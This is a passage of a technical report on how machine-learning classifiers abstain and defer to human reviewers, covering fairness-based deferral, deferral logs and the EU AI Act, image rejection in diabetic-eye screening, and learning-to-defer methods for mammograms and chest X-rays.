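In the paper's example, the classifier gives a woman who works in sales a 74% probability of a low income. She matches a rule for women in sales aged 60 to 69. The classifier predicted a low income for 90% of that group, but for only 40% of people of the same age and occupation who were not women. Two thirds of the white men most similar to her had a high income, compared with none of the most similar people who were not white men. IFAC therefore defers the case and shows the reviewer the rule and the people used for comparison.

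The system used this reason, because the rejector ran both checks before it abstained, but the reason may not have changed the outcome. If the confidence threshold is 0.70 for fair predictions and 0.55 for unfair ones, IFAC defers an unfair prediction with a confidence of 0.60. If the prediction had looked fair, IFAC would still have deferred it as uncertain. As with the memory snapshots, a log would show this only if it recorded the results of all the tests.

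Lenders and colleagues compared IFAC with a classifier that abstains only when it is uncertain, and aimed for 80% coverage with both. The table shows the results for a random forest on ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting whether people have a high or low income.

| | No abstention | Abstains when uncertain | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on decided cases | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| High earners predicted as low: white men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
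| High earners predicted as low: Black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |
| Largest difference among six groups, in points | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Abstaining by uncertainty improved accuracy but made the classifier less fair. IFAC narrowed the differences, partly by doing worse for white men. Its results were weaker at predicting reoffending in a dataset of criminal defendants in Wisconsin. With a random forest, IFAC was somewhat fairer than abstention by uncertainty, but with XGBoost the differences between racial groups were the same under both methods. The team attributes the weaker results to an overly strict test in the third step. When they counted every match with a rule as unfair, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across groups.

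The reversed predictions are harder to defend. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. But if a calibrated classifier gives a 60% probability of a low income, reversing the prediction makes it wrong 60% of the time. Consistent with this, settings that reversed more predictions in the experiments were less accurate, although they also narrowed the differences between groups. No reviewer sees these cases, so there is no explanation when the system overrules its own classifier.

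The paper gives two examples of how a reviewer might use the comparison in deferred cases. IFAC flagged low-income predictions for two Black women in management. Many of the white men in the first woman's comparison had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. The men in the second woman's comparison matched her on these features, so a reviewer might reverse hers. Lenders and colleagues wrote these examples themselves and did not test the system with reviewers. Reversing the second prediction may also be a mistake, because the dataset records what people earned, and if employers underpaid her, "low income" may be correct. Reversing it makes sense only if the prediction stands in for a decision about what she should receive, such as a salary offer.

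### What an attached rejector can explain

Schuster argues that merged abstention allows better explanations than a threshold attached afterwards. A merged model learns to associate input features with abstaining, so an explanation can cite those features, as it would for any other class. If someone asks why an attached threshold rejected an ambiguous case, the only direct answer is "because the certainty for providing a correct answer is below the threshold".

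Her evidence includes an experiment by Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues, who also developed the kind of abstaining network used for the cancer reports. They gave random labels to 10% of their training images and added a smudge to each one. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map of the areas that influenced the abstention highlighted the smudge.

The loan example shows that the objection is too strong. The bank's rejector is an attached threshold, yet "her income guarantees deferral, whatever her savings" is an exact statement about the input. The decision to reject is a function of the input even if the model never learned abstention as a class, so one can ask which features it depends on. One could also apply LIME to the classifier's highest probability, just as to an "abstain" output. Schuster accepts that an explainable classifier can explain a rejection indirectly,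 for example by showing that a dog's head looks like one breed and its tail like another. Counterfactual and abductive explanations are more direct because they explain the rejection itself.

The comparison also makes merged models look better than they are. The cancer network abstains when "abstain" has the highest probability, which is no more informative than a score below a threshold. The words that explain the abstention come from LIME, which someone has to run afterwards. Another drawback of merged models, which Hendrickx and colleagues noted, is that rejection is hard to separate from classification.

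IFAC's rejector is also attached, but it can give a specific reason because it tests for something specific. Having a specific test matters more than whether the rejector is attached or merged. If a registry wanted staff to know that its system had deferred a report because the sample came from a metastasis, the registry could add a test for metastasis to the rejector and measure how often that test is right.

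## What a deferral record should hold: a decision model's log and European law

An auditor can check the reason for a deferral only against what the system recorded at the time. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes EvaluatorDPT, a text classifier that keeps such a record. It reads a text and a claim, and outputs YES if the text supports the claim, NO if the text contradicts it, and TBD ("to be determined") if the text does not settle it. Other software then acts, blocks the action or sends the case to a reviewer. Chandrasekaran works for Simple Machine Mind, which developed the model, so the test results are the developer's own.

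### A learned label with thresholds on top

EvaluatorDPT learned TBD as a class. Most of its training examples came from public datasets in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and "neither" was relabeled as TBD. For example, a sentence saying that a manager approved one new project does not establish that the manager approved all of them. TBD therefore describes the text, and the model can predict it with very high confidence.

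The operator can also set a threshold for each class:

output = the class with the highest probability, if any class reaches its threshold; otherwise TBD

Suppose a bank asks whether an employer's letter shows that a loan applicant earns at least €30,000 a year, and sets the thresholds for YES, NO and TBD at 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.80 respectively, the output is TBD because the model classified the letter as inconclusive. If they are 0.62, 0.08 and 0.30, the output is again TBD, but only because no class reached 0.75. In the first case the applicant probably needs to send another document, while in the second someone should read the letter.

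When the thresholds differ, the published formula, read literally, can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the bank lowers the TBD threshold to 0.3 so that the system defers even on moderate signs of missing evidence. In the second case, TBD now reaches its threshold, so the formula returns the most probable class, YES. The change was meant to make the system more cautious, but the system now accepts the claim at a probability of 0.62. Comparing the most probable class with its own threshold would avoid this.

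TBD describes the text, but a learned abstention label can instead describe the model's knowledge. The models in *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) choose from a list of options that can include "I don't know". An earlier version's confidence and correctness on each question determined whether the new version was trained to answer or abstain. *GLiDE* distinguishes this learned option from a threshold that an application imposes afterwards, and notes that an application can use both. If the log records both as "abstained", a reviewer can't tell which one stopped the case.

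### How often TBD was right

EvaluatorDPT was 82.6% accurate on 44,597 test cases. Of the three classes, TBD had the lowest F1 score, at 0.796. This score combines the share of TBD outputs that were correct with the share of true TBD cases the model found. The table combines the published error counts with the class sizes.

| True label | Output YES | Output NO | Output TBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 12,539 | 994 | 1,350 |
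| NO | 1,014 | 13,108 | 1,528 |
| TBD | 1,729 | 1,143 | 11,192 |

Chandrasekaran counts TBD as an answer and therefore gives the model's coverage as 100%. If every TBD leads to a deferral, coverage is 68% and selective risk is 16%. More than half of the errors on decided cases, 2,872 of 4,880, occurred on texts where the model should have output TBD.

Confidence thresholds cannot reliably catch these errors, because the model's average confidence was 0.74 when it wrongly output YES for a TBD case. In one test case, the text calls a man named Bauerstein clever and the claim is that he was old. The text gives no age, but the model output NO with a confidence of 0.715, so a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted the answer.

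The paper compares the model with a version that cannot output TBD. The model's average F1 over the three classes is 0.825, and the other version's is 0.495. This proves little, because a version that cannot output TBD must score zero on that class, so its average cannot exceed 0.667. A fairer test would train a classifier on YES and NO alone, let it abstain below a threshold, and compare it with the paper's model at the same coverage. Chandrasekaran lists separately trained baselines and tests in other domains as future work. Results on sentence pairs may not carry over to loan letters.

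### What the log leaves out

Each prediction produces a record with an input identifier, the model's identifier and version, the three probabilities, the threshold and the final label. An auditor can use these to work out whether the learned label or the threshold caused a deferral. The paper's second list of fields has a policy version instead of the threshold, which is enough only if the operator keeps every old policy.

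A deferral record should include the model version, because retraining can change how often a model defers even when its accuracy stays the same. A final round of training on 323 difficult examples left the average F1 practically unchanged, but the share of TBD outputs on the test set fell from 32.2% to 31.6%, a drop of about 290 cases. Without the version in the log, an auditor might conclude that the cases had become easier.

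The log contains probabilities and a policy, but not the cause of a deferral, such as missing text. The model reads at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and drops the rest, and none of the listed fields would show this.

### The model's own flag and the system's trigger

A language model can also flag that it should abstain, and a system can record the flag without acting on it. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, with up to 18 still frames for each. The model returned an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, a flag for abstaining, and the range of frames that supported the answer. The system logged the flag but ignored it, and abstained when the confidence was below an externally set threshold.

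Besides applying the threshold, the system abstained if the output was unreadable, the confidence was missing or the answer was null. The prompt told the model to return a null answer when it abstained, so the model could still stop a case itself, but it almost never did. With the threshold at zero, the system accepted 296 answers, of which 23.6% were wrong. Three outputs were unreadable, so the model returned at most one null answer.

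At a threshold of 0.71, the system accepted 191 answers and the error rate fell to 9.4%. The published counts imply that the threshold alone stopped 105 of the other 109 cases. A log with a single "abstained" field would not separate those 105 cases from the three unreadable outputs, which a technician is better placed to handle than a reviewer.

The flag and the trigger belong in separate fields because the flag is itself a model output and may be wrong, as with the language models that chose "Unknown" on logic problems they could often solve. With both fields, an auditor can find the cases that the model flagged but the system answered anyway, and measure how many of those answers were wrong. If the error rate is high, the operator could make the flag a trigger. A field that recorded only the system's abstentions would miss the flagged cases that the system answered.

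The log should also record the exact threshold. Lowering it from 0.71 to 0.625 let through 72 more answers, probably because the model tends to report round numbers such as 0.7 and 0.9.

Ortiz then reduced the evidence to six frames per video, a third of the original number. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence. The result supports this conclusion only weakly, because the overall error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, which gave little reason for confidence to fall much. At the 0.71 threshold, the system accepted fewer answers, and the error rate among those it accepted stayed at about 9%.

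A second, more convincing test measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter. When the model saw frames only from the first half of each video, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, but the average probability of its top answer fell by only one point. A confidence score may therefore not show that half of the evidence is missing, so the log should record missing inputs separately. Ortiz stored a file for each video with the time of every frame and a digital fingerprint of its contents, so an auditor could see which parts of the video the model had received.

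### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires logging and oversight for high-risk AI systems. These include systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit assessment and recruitment, and some that are part of products such as medical devices. A provider develops the system, and a deployer uses it.

None of the five relevant articles expressly requires a system to record why it abstained. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the text, and a court or regulator could interpret it differently. The dates apply to systems listed in Annex III.

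| Article | Duty | Applies from | Must the record include the reason for an abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 | Not expressly, but the abstention itself probably belongs in the log |
| 14 | People can understand, monitor and override the system | 2 December 2027 | No, but the reviewer may need to see the reason |
| 19 | Providers keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | No |
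| 26 | Deployers assign competent people to oversight and keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | No |
| 86 | Deployers explain the system's role in certain decisions to the people affected | Apparently 2 August 2026 | Not expressly, but they may be unable to explain it without a record |

Article 12, which Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* reproduces, requires systems to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after its release and monitoring its use. A sudden rise in deferrals could reveal a faulty scanner, so abstentions seem to count as relevant events. A regulator could argue that the reasons for them must be logged too, since the number of deferrals alone does not distinguish a faulty scanner from a run of difficult cases. A provider could reply that the article requires only a log of events, not explanations of them.

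The article lists log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits input that led to no match, so if the system abstained on a face, the required log might contain nothing about that face.

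Article 14 comes closest to requiring a reason, because it requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly. A loan officer can hardly interpret "TBD" without knowing whether the letter was inconclusive or the model was unsure. But a system could display the reason without storing it.

The log-keeping duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover logs that the system generates automatically, whatever they contain. They may not cover a reviewer's decision recorded in a separate case-management program. The retention period must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose, although data-protection law can set a different limit.

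Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A deferral makes it unclear whether the article applies. If the loan officer read only the applicant's documents, the bank could argue that the decision was not based on the system's output. That argument would be weaker if the officer also saw a score of 0.62 for YES. The bank would need a record of what the officer saw to settle the matter.

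The National Law Review reports that the original date for systems in Annex III was 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed it in July 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19* gives a date of 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections define high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before those sections take effect.

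The European Union also exempted systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

### A record for one deferred case

Suppose the bank deferred the letter that scored 0.62 for YES. An invented record of the case could look like this:

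| Field | Entry | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application 20817; stored copy of the letter with its digital fingerprint | Whether the model gives the same scores on the same text |
| Versions | Model 2.3; threshold policy 7 (0.75 for every class) | Whether a newer model or policy would change the result |
| Scores | YES 0.62, NO 0.08, TBD 0.30 | Whether the scores are calibrated, using many records |
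| Model's own choice | YES | How often the model was right when a trigger overruled it |
| Trigger: low top score | Fired: 0.62, minimum 0.75 | How many cases this trigger alone deferred |
| Trigger: text too long | Fired: 171 tokens, maximum 128 | Whether long letters lead to more errors |
| Trigger: novelty | Did not fire: distance 1.8, maximum 3.0 | Whether a lower maximum would have caught other errors |
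| Missing inputs | Last 43 tokens of the letter; January payslip | Whether supplying them changes the scores |
| Route | To a loan officer on 3 March 2028; opened after four hours | Whether similar cases took the same route, and how long they waited |
| Shown to the reviewer | Full letter and both reasons, but no scores | Whether reviewers decide differently when they see scores |
| Reviewer's decision | NO: regular pay is €27,600 | How often a second reviewer agrees |
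| Later outcome | 16 October 2028: tax statement confirms €27,600 | Whether the reviewer was right and the model wrong |

The letter begins with the applicant's total pay of €32,600. Its last sentence, which the model never received, explains that €5,000 of this was a one-off bonus. The auditor can test whether the missing sentence mattered by shortening the rest of the letter, including the last sentence and running the model again. If the score for YES falls sharply, the bank should find a way to process long letters in full. If the score stays near 0.62, the low score has some other cause.

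As with the gates in the memory system, switching off only one of the two triggers that fired would not have changed the outcome. Because the record includes every trigger and the model's own choice, the auditor can also work out that with both triggers off, the system would have answered YES, which was wrong.

EvaluatorDPT's log covers the first three fields of this record, although it identifies the input without storing a copy. The bank would have to collect most of the rest from other programs and link the entries by application number. It would also need records of the cases the classifier decided itself, since an auditor can't calculate selective risk from deferred cases alone.

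The later outcome is the hardest field to fill. In this example, the bank saw the tax statement only because it had offered the applicant a smaller loan. It would rarely learn the true income of someone it had turned away, so error rates calculated from these records would mostly describe people who received a loan. The statement also arrived more than seven months after the deferral, so if the bank had deleted its logs after six months, the auditor would have had no scores to compare with the statement.

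## Eye screening in Thailand: when the reason is a poor image

The bank's deferral record had a field for missing inputs because another document can sometimes settle a case when rereading the file can't. Eye screening involves the same choice between rereading the evidence and gathering more, but the person affected is sitting in the clinic. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness without early treatment. To check for it, a nurse photographs the retina through the pupil. Someone then grades the photograph as showing no retinopathy or a mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (most advanced) form.

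Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google installed a classifier in 11 of its clinics, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses to study how the clinics used it, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Before the classifier arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually got an answer one or two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but could not tell how severe it was. The classifier could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

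### More than a fifth of the photographs

Google designed the system to reject any photograph below a set quality threshold. MIT Technology Review reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in the Thai clinics. The share of patients affected may have been higher. For example, if a clinic photographs each eye once and the system rejects a fifth of the photographs, the share of patients with at least one rejected photograph is 20% when rejections always come in pairs and 36% when the two eyes fail independently.

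The proportion of ungradable results can vary widely with the denominator. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) tested a camera in Liberia that works without drops to widen the pupil. Of the initial 3,164 photographs, 26.7% were ungradable. After people whose eye conditions prevented a good photograph were excluded, 11.7% of the remaining 1,357 participants had no gradable eye. Among participants with at least one gradable eye, 5.8% of photographs were ungradable.

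The Thai classifier was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Pupils narrow in a bright room, so less of the camera's light reaches the retina and parts of the photograph come out dark. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blur and dark areas as reasons for refusal and notes that lighting varied between clinics.

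A refusal meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused photograph showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Uploading each photograph to a remote server for processing took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. If the quality check also ran on the server, nurses would have learned that a photograph was unusable only after this wait, which a check on the clinic's own computer would avoid.

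### One code for several problems

The right response to the code "ungradable" depends on what spoiled the photograph.

| Problem | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The patient moved or blinked | Take another photograph | Seconds |
| The room was too bright | Darken it and let the pupil widen | Minutes |
| The pupil stayed small | Give dilating drops | Part of the same visit |
| A cataract clouds the lens | Refer the patient for an eye examination | Another visit |
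| The threshold was stricter than a specialist's judgment | Send the specialist the photograph | Hours to weeks, but no travel |

A quality check can try to identify what is wrong with an image. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (2022) describes a program that checks the photographs patients take for remote consultations, with separate checks for blur and poor lighting. In a trial with 98 patients, it rated a random blurred photograph as more likely to be blurred than a random unblurred one 84% of the time. The equivalent figure for poor lighting was 70%, so advice to improve the light would be less reliable than advice to hold the camera still. Patients took 1.7 photographs on average, and the extra ones added about 30 seconds. The program rejected all four attempts from thirteen patients, so such a system needs a limit on retakes and another option for people who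 reach it.

Dilating drops help many of the patients for whom retakes fail. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019) reports a study of 700 people with diabetes, in which two physicians took photographs with a hand-held camera and graded them. Without drops, 31% had at least one eye that at least one physician could not grade, and 12% had two eyes that neither physician could grade. With drops, these shares fell to 11.4% and 1.1%. Drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for some hours, which is a reason to try another photograph first.

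Some eyes remain unreadable whatever the nurse does. In the same study, the reference examination was impossible in 40 eyes, and 37 of these had advanced clouding of the lens. For these patients, the refusal is a sign of a condition that needs a doctor's attention even if the retina is healthy.

### Reading the same photograph

The researchers in Thailand changed their protocol during the study. Instead of referring every patient with an ungradable photograph, they had eye specialists review the photograph alongside the patient's medical records. Beede writes that this helped ensure that referrals were necessary and reduced travel, missed work and anxiety. The specialists had the same photograph as the classifier but could also use the records.

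Specialists can grade some of the photographs that an AI system refuses. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Google's system at 45 sites. They randomly sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients. The system refused 947 (20.9%), while panels of three ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) ungradable. Even if the system refused every photograph that the panels could not grade, the panels could grade at least 351 of the 947, or 37%. For those patients, sending the photograph to a specialist could have made a journey unnecessary.

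Staff at the Indian sites were supposed to take up to three photographs of each eye, then give dilating drops if all were ungradable. But the researchers sampled from all uses of the system, so some refused photographs may have been early attempts that staff later replaced. The 20.9% therefore does not measure how often the whole procedure failed.

Specialists also disagree about which photographs are readable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) reports that readers in one American programme rejected between 3% and 27% of photographs. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening* (2023) describes 105 photographs from Kenya that one grader had called ungradable. A second grader considered 46 of them readable and saw no retinopathy in 34 of those. This fits the Thai nurses' complaint, but someone willing to grade a blurred photograph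 may grade it wrongly. A rejector trained on the reviewers' expected errors could take this into account.

Rereading the photographs would have helped much less in Germany. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, screened 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre without dilating their pupils. IDx-DR, a system that works without a specialist's review, gave a result for 1,145 of them. An ophthalmologist could grade the photographs of 1,217, only 72 more, so most of the patients without a result from IDx-DR probably needed new photographs or an examination with dilated pupils.

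### A strict gate and a loose one

A strict image-quality threshold raises the classifier's measured accuracy because it removes photographs on which the classifier would make more mistakes. Brant and colleagues state that their threshold was set to favour accuracy. On gradable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases. However, it refused photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. The researchers suggest cataracts and pupils that do not widen fully as possible causes.

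The German study compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, which scores every photograph from 0 to 5 for the severity of retinopathy, even if it marks the photograph as too poor in quality. All patients had an eye examination with dilated pupils for comparison. Sensitivity in the table is the share of patients with more than mild retinopathy whom the system identified. The last column shows RetCAD's results after the researchers lowered its referral threshold to a score of 0.1. The last two rows assume that every patient without a result goes to an ophthalmologist.

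| | IDx-DR | RetCAD | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result | 571 | 98 | 98 |
| Sensitivity, patients with a result | 90% | 70% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases missed | 2 | 13 | 2 |

IDx-DR's sensitivity falls from 90% to 53% when the calculation includes patients without a result. Of its 900 referrals, 571 (63%) were for people without a usable set of photographs, including 438 whose photographs were refused for poor quality. With its usual settings, RetCAD would refer far fewer people but miss 13 severe cases.

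The loose gate may not explain all 13 misses, because the two systems also differ in how they detect disease. After the researchers lowered RetCAD's referral threshold, it missed only two severe cases on the same photographs and still referred 134 fewer people than IDx-DR. A lower threshold can therefore offset some of the risk of accepting poor photographs. The researchers chose the new threshold on the same patients they used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. RetCAD was also more accurate on better photographs, which is more direct evidence that a loose gate lets errors through.

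An image-quality check can be too lenient to catch most unreadable photographs. In an Indian public-health programme, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of these had cataracts. The AI system rejected only four of the 50 and none of the 21 with cataracts, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025). A patient with a cataract could therefore go home with a result based on a photograph that the graders considered unreadable, and without a referral for the cataract.

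### Patients who never arrive

A referral protects a patient only if a specialist then sees them. Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, followed 3,121 screening examinations in Pennsylvania that had ended with advice to see an eye specialist. Ophthalmologists had graded the photographs without AI. Only 32.3% of the examinations led to a recorded visit within 180 days. The published counts imply a rate of 28% (118 of 418) for examinations without a readable photograph, compared with 33% for readable ones and 47% for those that showed severe retinopathy.

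Attendance was probably higher than recorded, because some patients may have seen specialists outside the health system whose records the researchers could not access. Patients whom staff contacted by the next day were more likely to attend. But among those without a readable photograph, the only factor clearly related to attendance was how often they missed other medical appointments. That group was much smaller, so the researchers could easily have failed to detect a benefit from early contact.

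Attendance has been better where patients learned the AI system's result during the screening visit. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) includes an American study in which 35.5% of patients attended within three months after AI screening, compared with 12% in the control group. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that immediate results raised attendance in Rwanda from 39.6% to 51.5%, and that in a trial with young Americans who had abnormal results, 64% saw a specialist, compared with 22% of the control group. These gains may not extend to refusals, because a patient who hears that the photograph failed has learned nothing about their eyes and may see less reason to travel.

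Yet patients who are refused a result have at least as much reason to attend a follow-up examination. The German figures imply that 130 of the 571 patients without an IDx-DR result, or 23%, had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those with a result. If only 28% of the 130 attended, as in Pennsylvania, about 93 would go unexamined. IDx-DR missed 18 such patients among those it assessed, and its sensitivity of 90% includes only those 18 as misses. The calculation combines two very different groups of patients, and poor attendance would also reduce the benefit of correct referrals. Even so, the calculation suggests that a screening programme could lose more patients through refusals than through wrong results.

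More referrals may not solve this where specialists are scarce. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, warn that specialist care after screening may be unavailable in poorer countries, even if more patients follow the advice to seek it. Taking a second photograph or using dilating drops at the first visit would spare some patients a referral and leave specialists more time for patients whose eyes can't be photographed clearly.

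## Breast and chest X-rays: deferring when the reviewer is more likely to be right

In the Indian eye-screening study, ophthalmologists could grade only some of the photographs that the classifier rejected. Low confidence indicates only that the classifier may be wrong. Deferring a case improves the result only if the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to be right about it, and cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

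### A thousand X-rays

In this invented example, a classifier and a reviewer each examine the same 1,000 X-rays, 800 easy and 200 hard. The table gives the number each gets right.

| Who decides | Easy (800) | Hard (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Reviewer | 720 (90%) | 130 (65%) | 850 (85%) |
| Classifier on easy, reviewer on hard | 760 (95%) | 130 (65%) | 890 (89%) |

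A hospital that knew only the reviewer's overall accuracy might expect the reviewer to get 85% of the hard cases right, or 170. Together with the classifier's 760 correct cases, that would make overall accuracy 93%. It is actually 89%, because the reviewer also does worse on hard cases. If the reviewer were right on only 55% of them, deferral would lower overall accuracy to 87%, one point below the classifier alone. The classifier's confidence scores would be the same either way, so the hospital could not use them to decide whether to defer.

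A reviewer who is less accurate than the classifier overall, like the one in the table, can still be worth consulting on the hard cases if reviews are cheap. The hospital gets ten more right answers from 200 reviews, so it pays for 20 reviews for each error it avoids.

### Comparing two expected losses

Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier is right about case x, and h(x) the probability that the reviewer is right about it. With a loss of 1 for an error, keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − m(x), as under Chow's rule. Deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − h(x), plus the cost of a review, c. The system should therefore defer when

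1 − h(x) + c < 1 − m(x), or equivalently h(x) − m(x) > c.

On the hard X-rays, the reviewer's probability of being right is 0.05 higher than the classifier's, so deferral makes sense only if the loss from a review is less than a twentieth of the loss from an error. On the easy ones, the reviewer is less likely to be right than the classifier, so the classifier should keep them even if a review adds no loss.

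Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer. They showed that the older approach, which applies the same penalty to every rejection as Chow's rule does, is a special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input. In their example, a classifier is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the classifier should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. They apply the same reasoning to fairness. If the reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased classifier should defer fewer of that group's cases.

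The remaining problem is to estimate h(x). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a network on past cases with a known true class and a recorded reviewer's decision. The network has one output for each class and another for "defer", and training minimises

penalty = −ln(p_true) − ln(p_defer) if the reviewer was right
penalty = −ln(p_true) if the reviewer was wrong

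Here p_true and p_defer are the probabilities that the network gives to the true class and to deferral. Training rewards deferral only on cases that the reviewer got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the top class's output approaches m/(1 + h) and the deferral output approaches h/(1 + h). For a hard X-ray these are 0.60/1.65 = 0.364 and 0.65/1.65 = 0.394. Deferral has the higher output, as the rule requires when reviews are free.

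One can reverse this calculation to recover both probabilities, 0.60 and 0.65, and log them. The reviewer would learn much more from these than from "low confidence", since they indicate that the case is likely to be hard for both the classifier and the reviewer. But a real network's outputs only approximate the ideal values, and a deferral output above 0.5 would imply that the reviewer's probability of being right is above 1.

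A simpler method trains the classifier first, then trains a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compares the two confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case in which this fails. The data contain a larger and a smaller group, the reviewer classifies the larger group perfectly, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Training the classifier alone fits one line to both groups, which probably separates the classes in neither. Training the classifier and rejector together can fit the line to the smaller group alone, because the reviewer handles the larger one.

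### CoDoC: learning where clinicians do better

Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic classifier, because regulators approved a fixed version or the manufacturer keeps its workings secret. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a rejector called CoDoC for this situation. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the true result, such as a biopsy finding, but it never processes the images themselves.

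The classifier proposes "cancer" if the score is above a cut-off. Below the cut-off, it proposes "no cancer" for everyone, so deferring those cases can only add detected cancers and unnecessary recalls. Suppose 1,000 past mammograms (breast X-rays) had scores in a narrow band just below the cut-off, and 20 of the women had cancer. If clinicians recalled 12 of these 20 and 50 of the 980 healthy women, deferring the band would detect 12 more cancers and cause 50 unnecessary recalls. Above the cut-off, deferral avoids unnecessary recalls but may miss cancers. The designer sets a weight for detecting cancer relative to avoiding false alarms, and CoDoC defers at every score where the weighted result favours the clinician. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) gives an illustration in which these are the scores in the middle.

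When the past cases include few cancers, many deferral ranges can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths the distributions of scores before it compares the classifier with the clinicians. On large datasets, smoothing performed almost the same as searching directly for the best thresholds. It did better on new cases from an American dataset that had only 26 cancers available for tuning.

An accurate reason code for a CoDoC deferral would be "clinicians did better on past cases with this score". This describes a group of cases and may not hold for the image in question. CoDoC always makes the same deferral decision for two mammograms with the same score, even if a radiologist would find one easy to read and the other impossible.

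### Results on past mammograms and chest X-rays

Dvijotham and colleagues simulated deferral on past cases. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the method cleared). In British double reading, two people read each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result.

| Cases and reviewers | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Classifier alone |
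|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, double reading | 68.3% / 96.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| UK mammograms, one reader | 64.4% / 96.5% | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| New York mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, system 3 | 89.2% / 67.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, system 5 | 91.8% / 71.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% |

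The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Deferring to double reading detected about as many cancers as double reading everyone, with fewer false alarms, and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary gives the reduction in false alarms as 25%, but it is about 20% when calculated from the specificities in the table.

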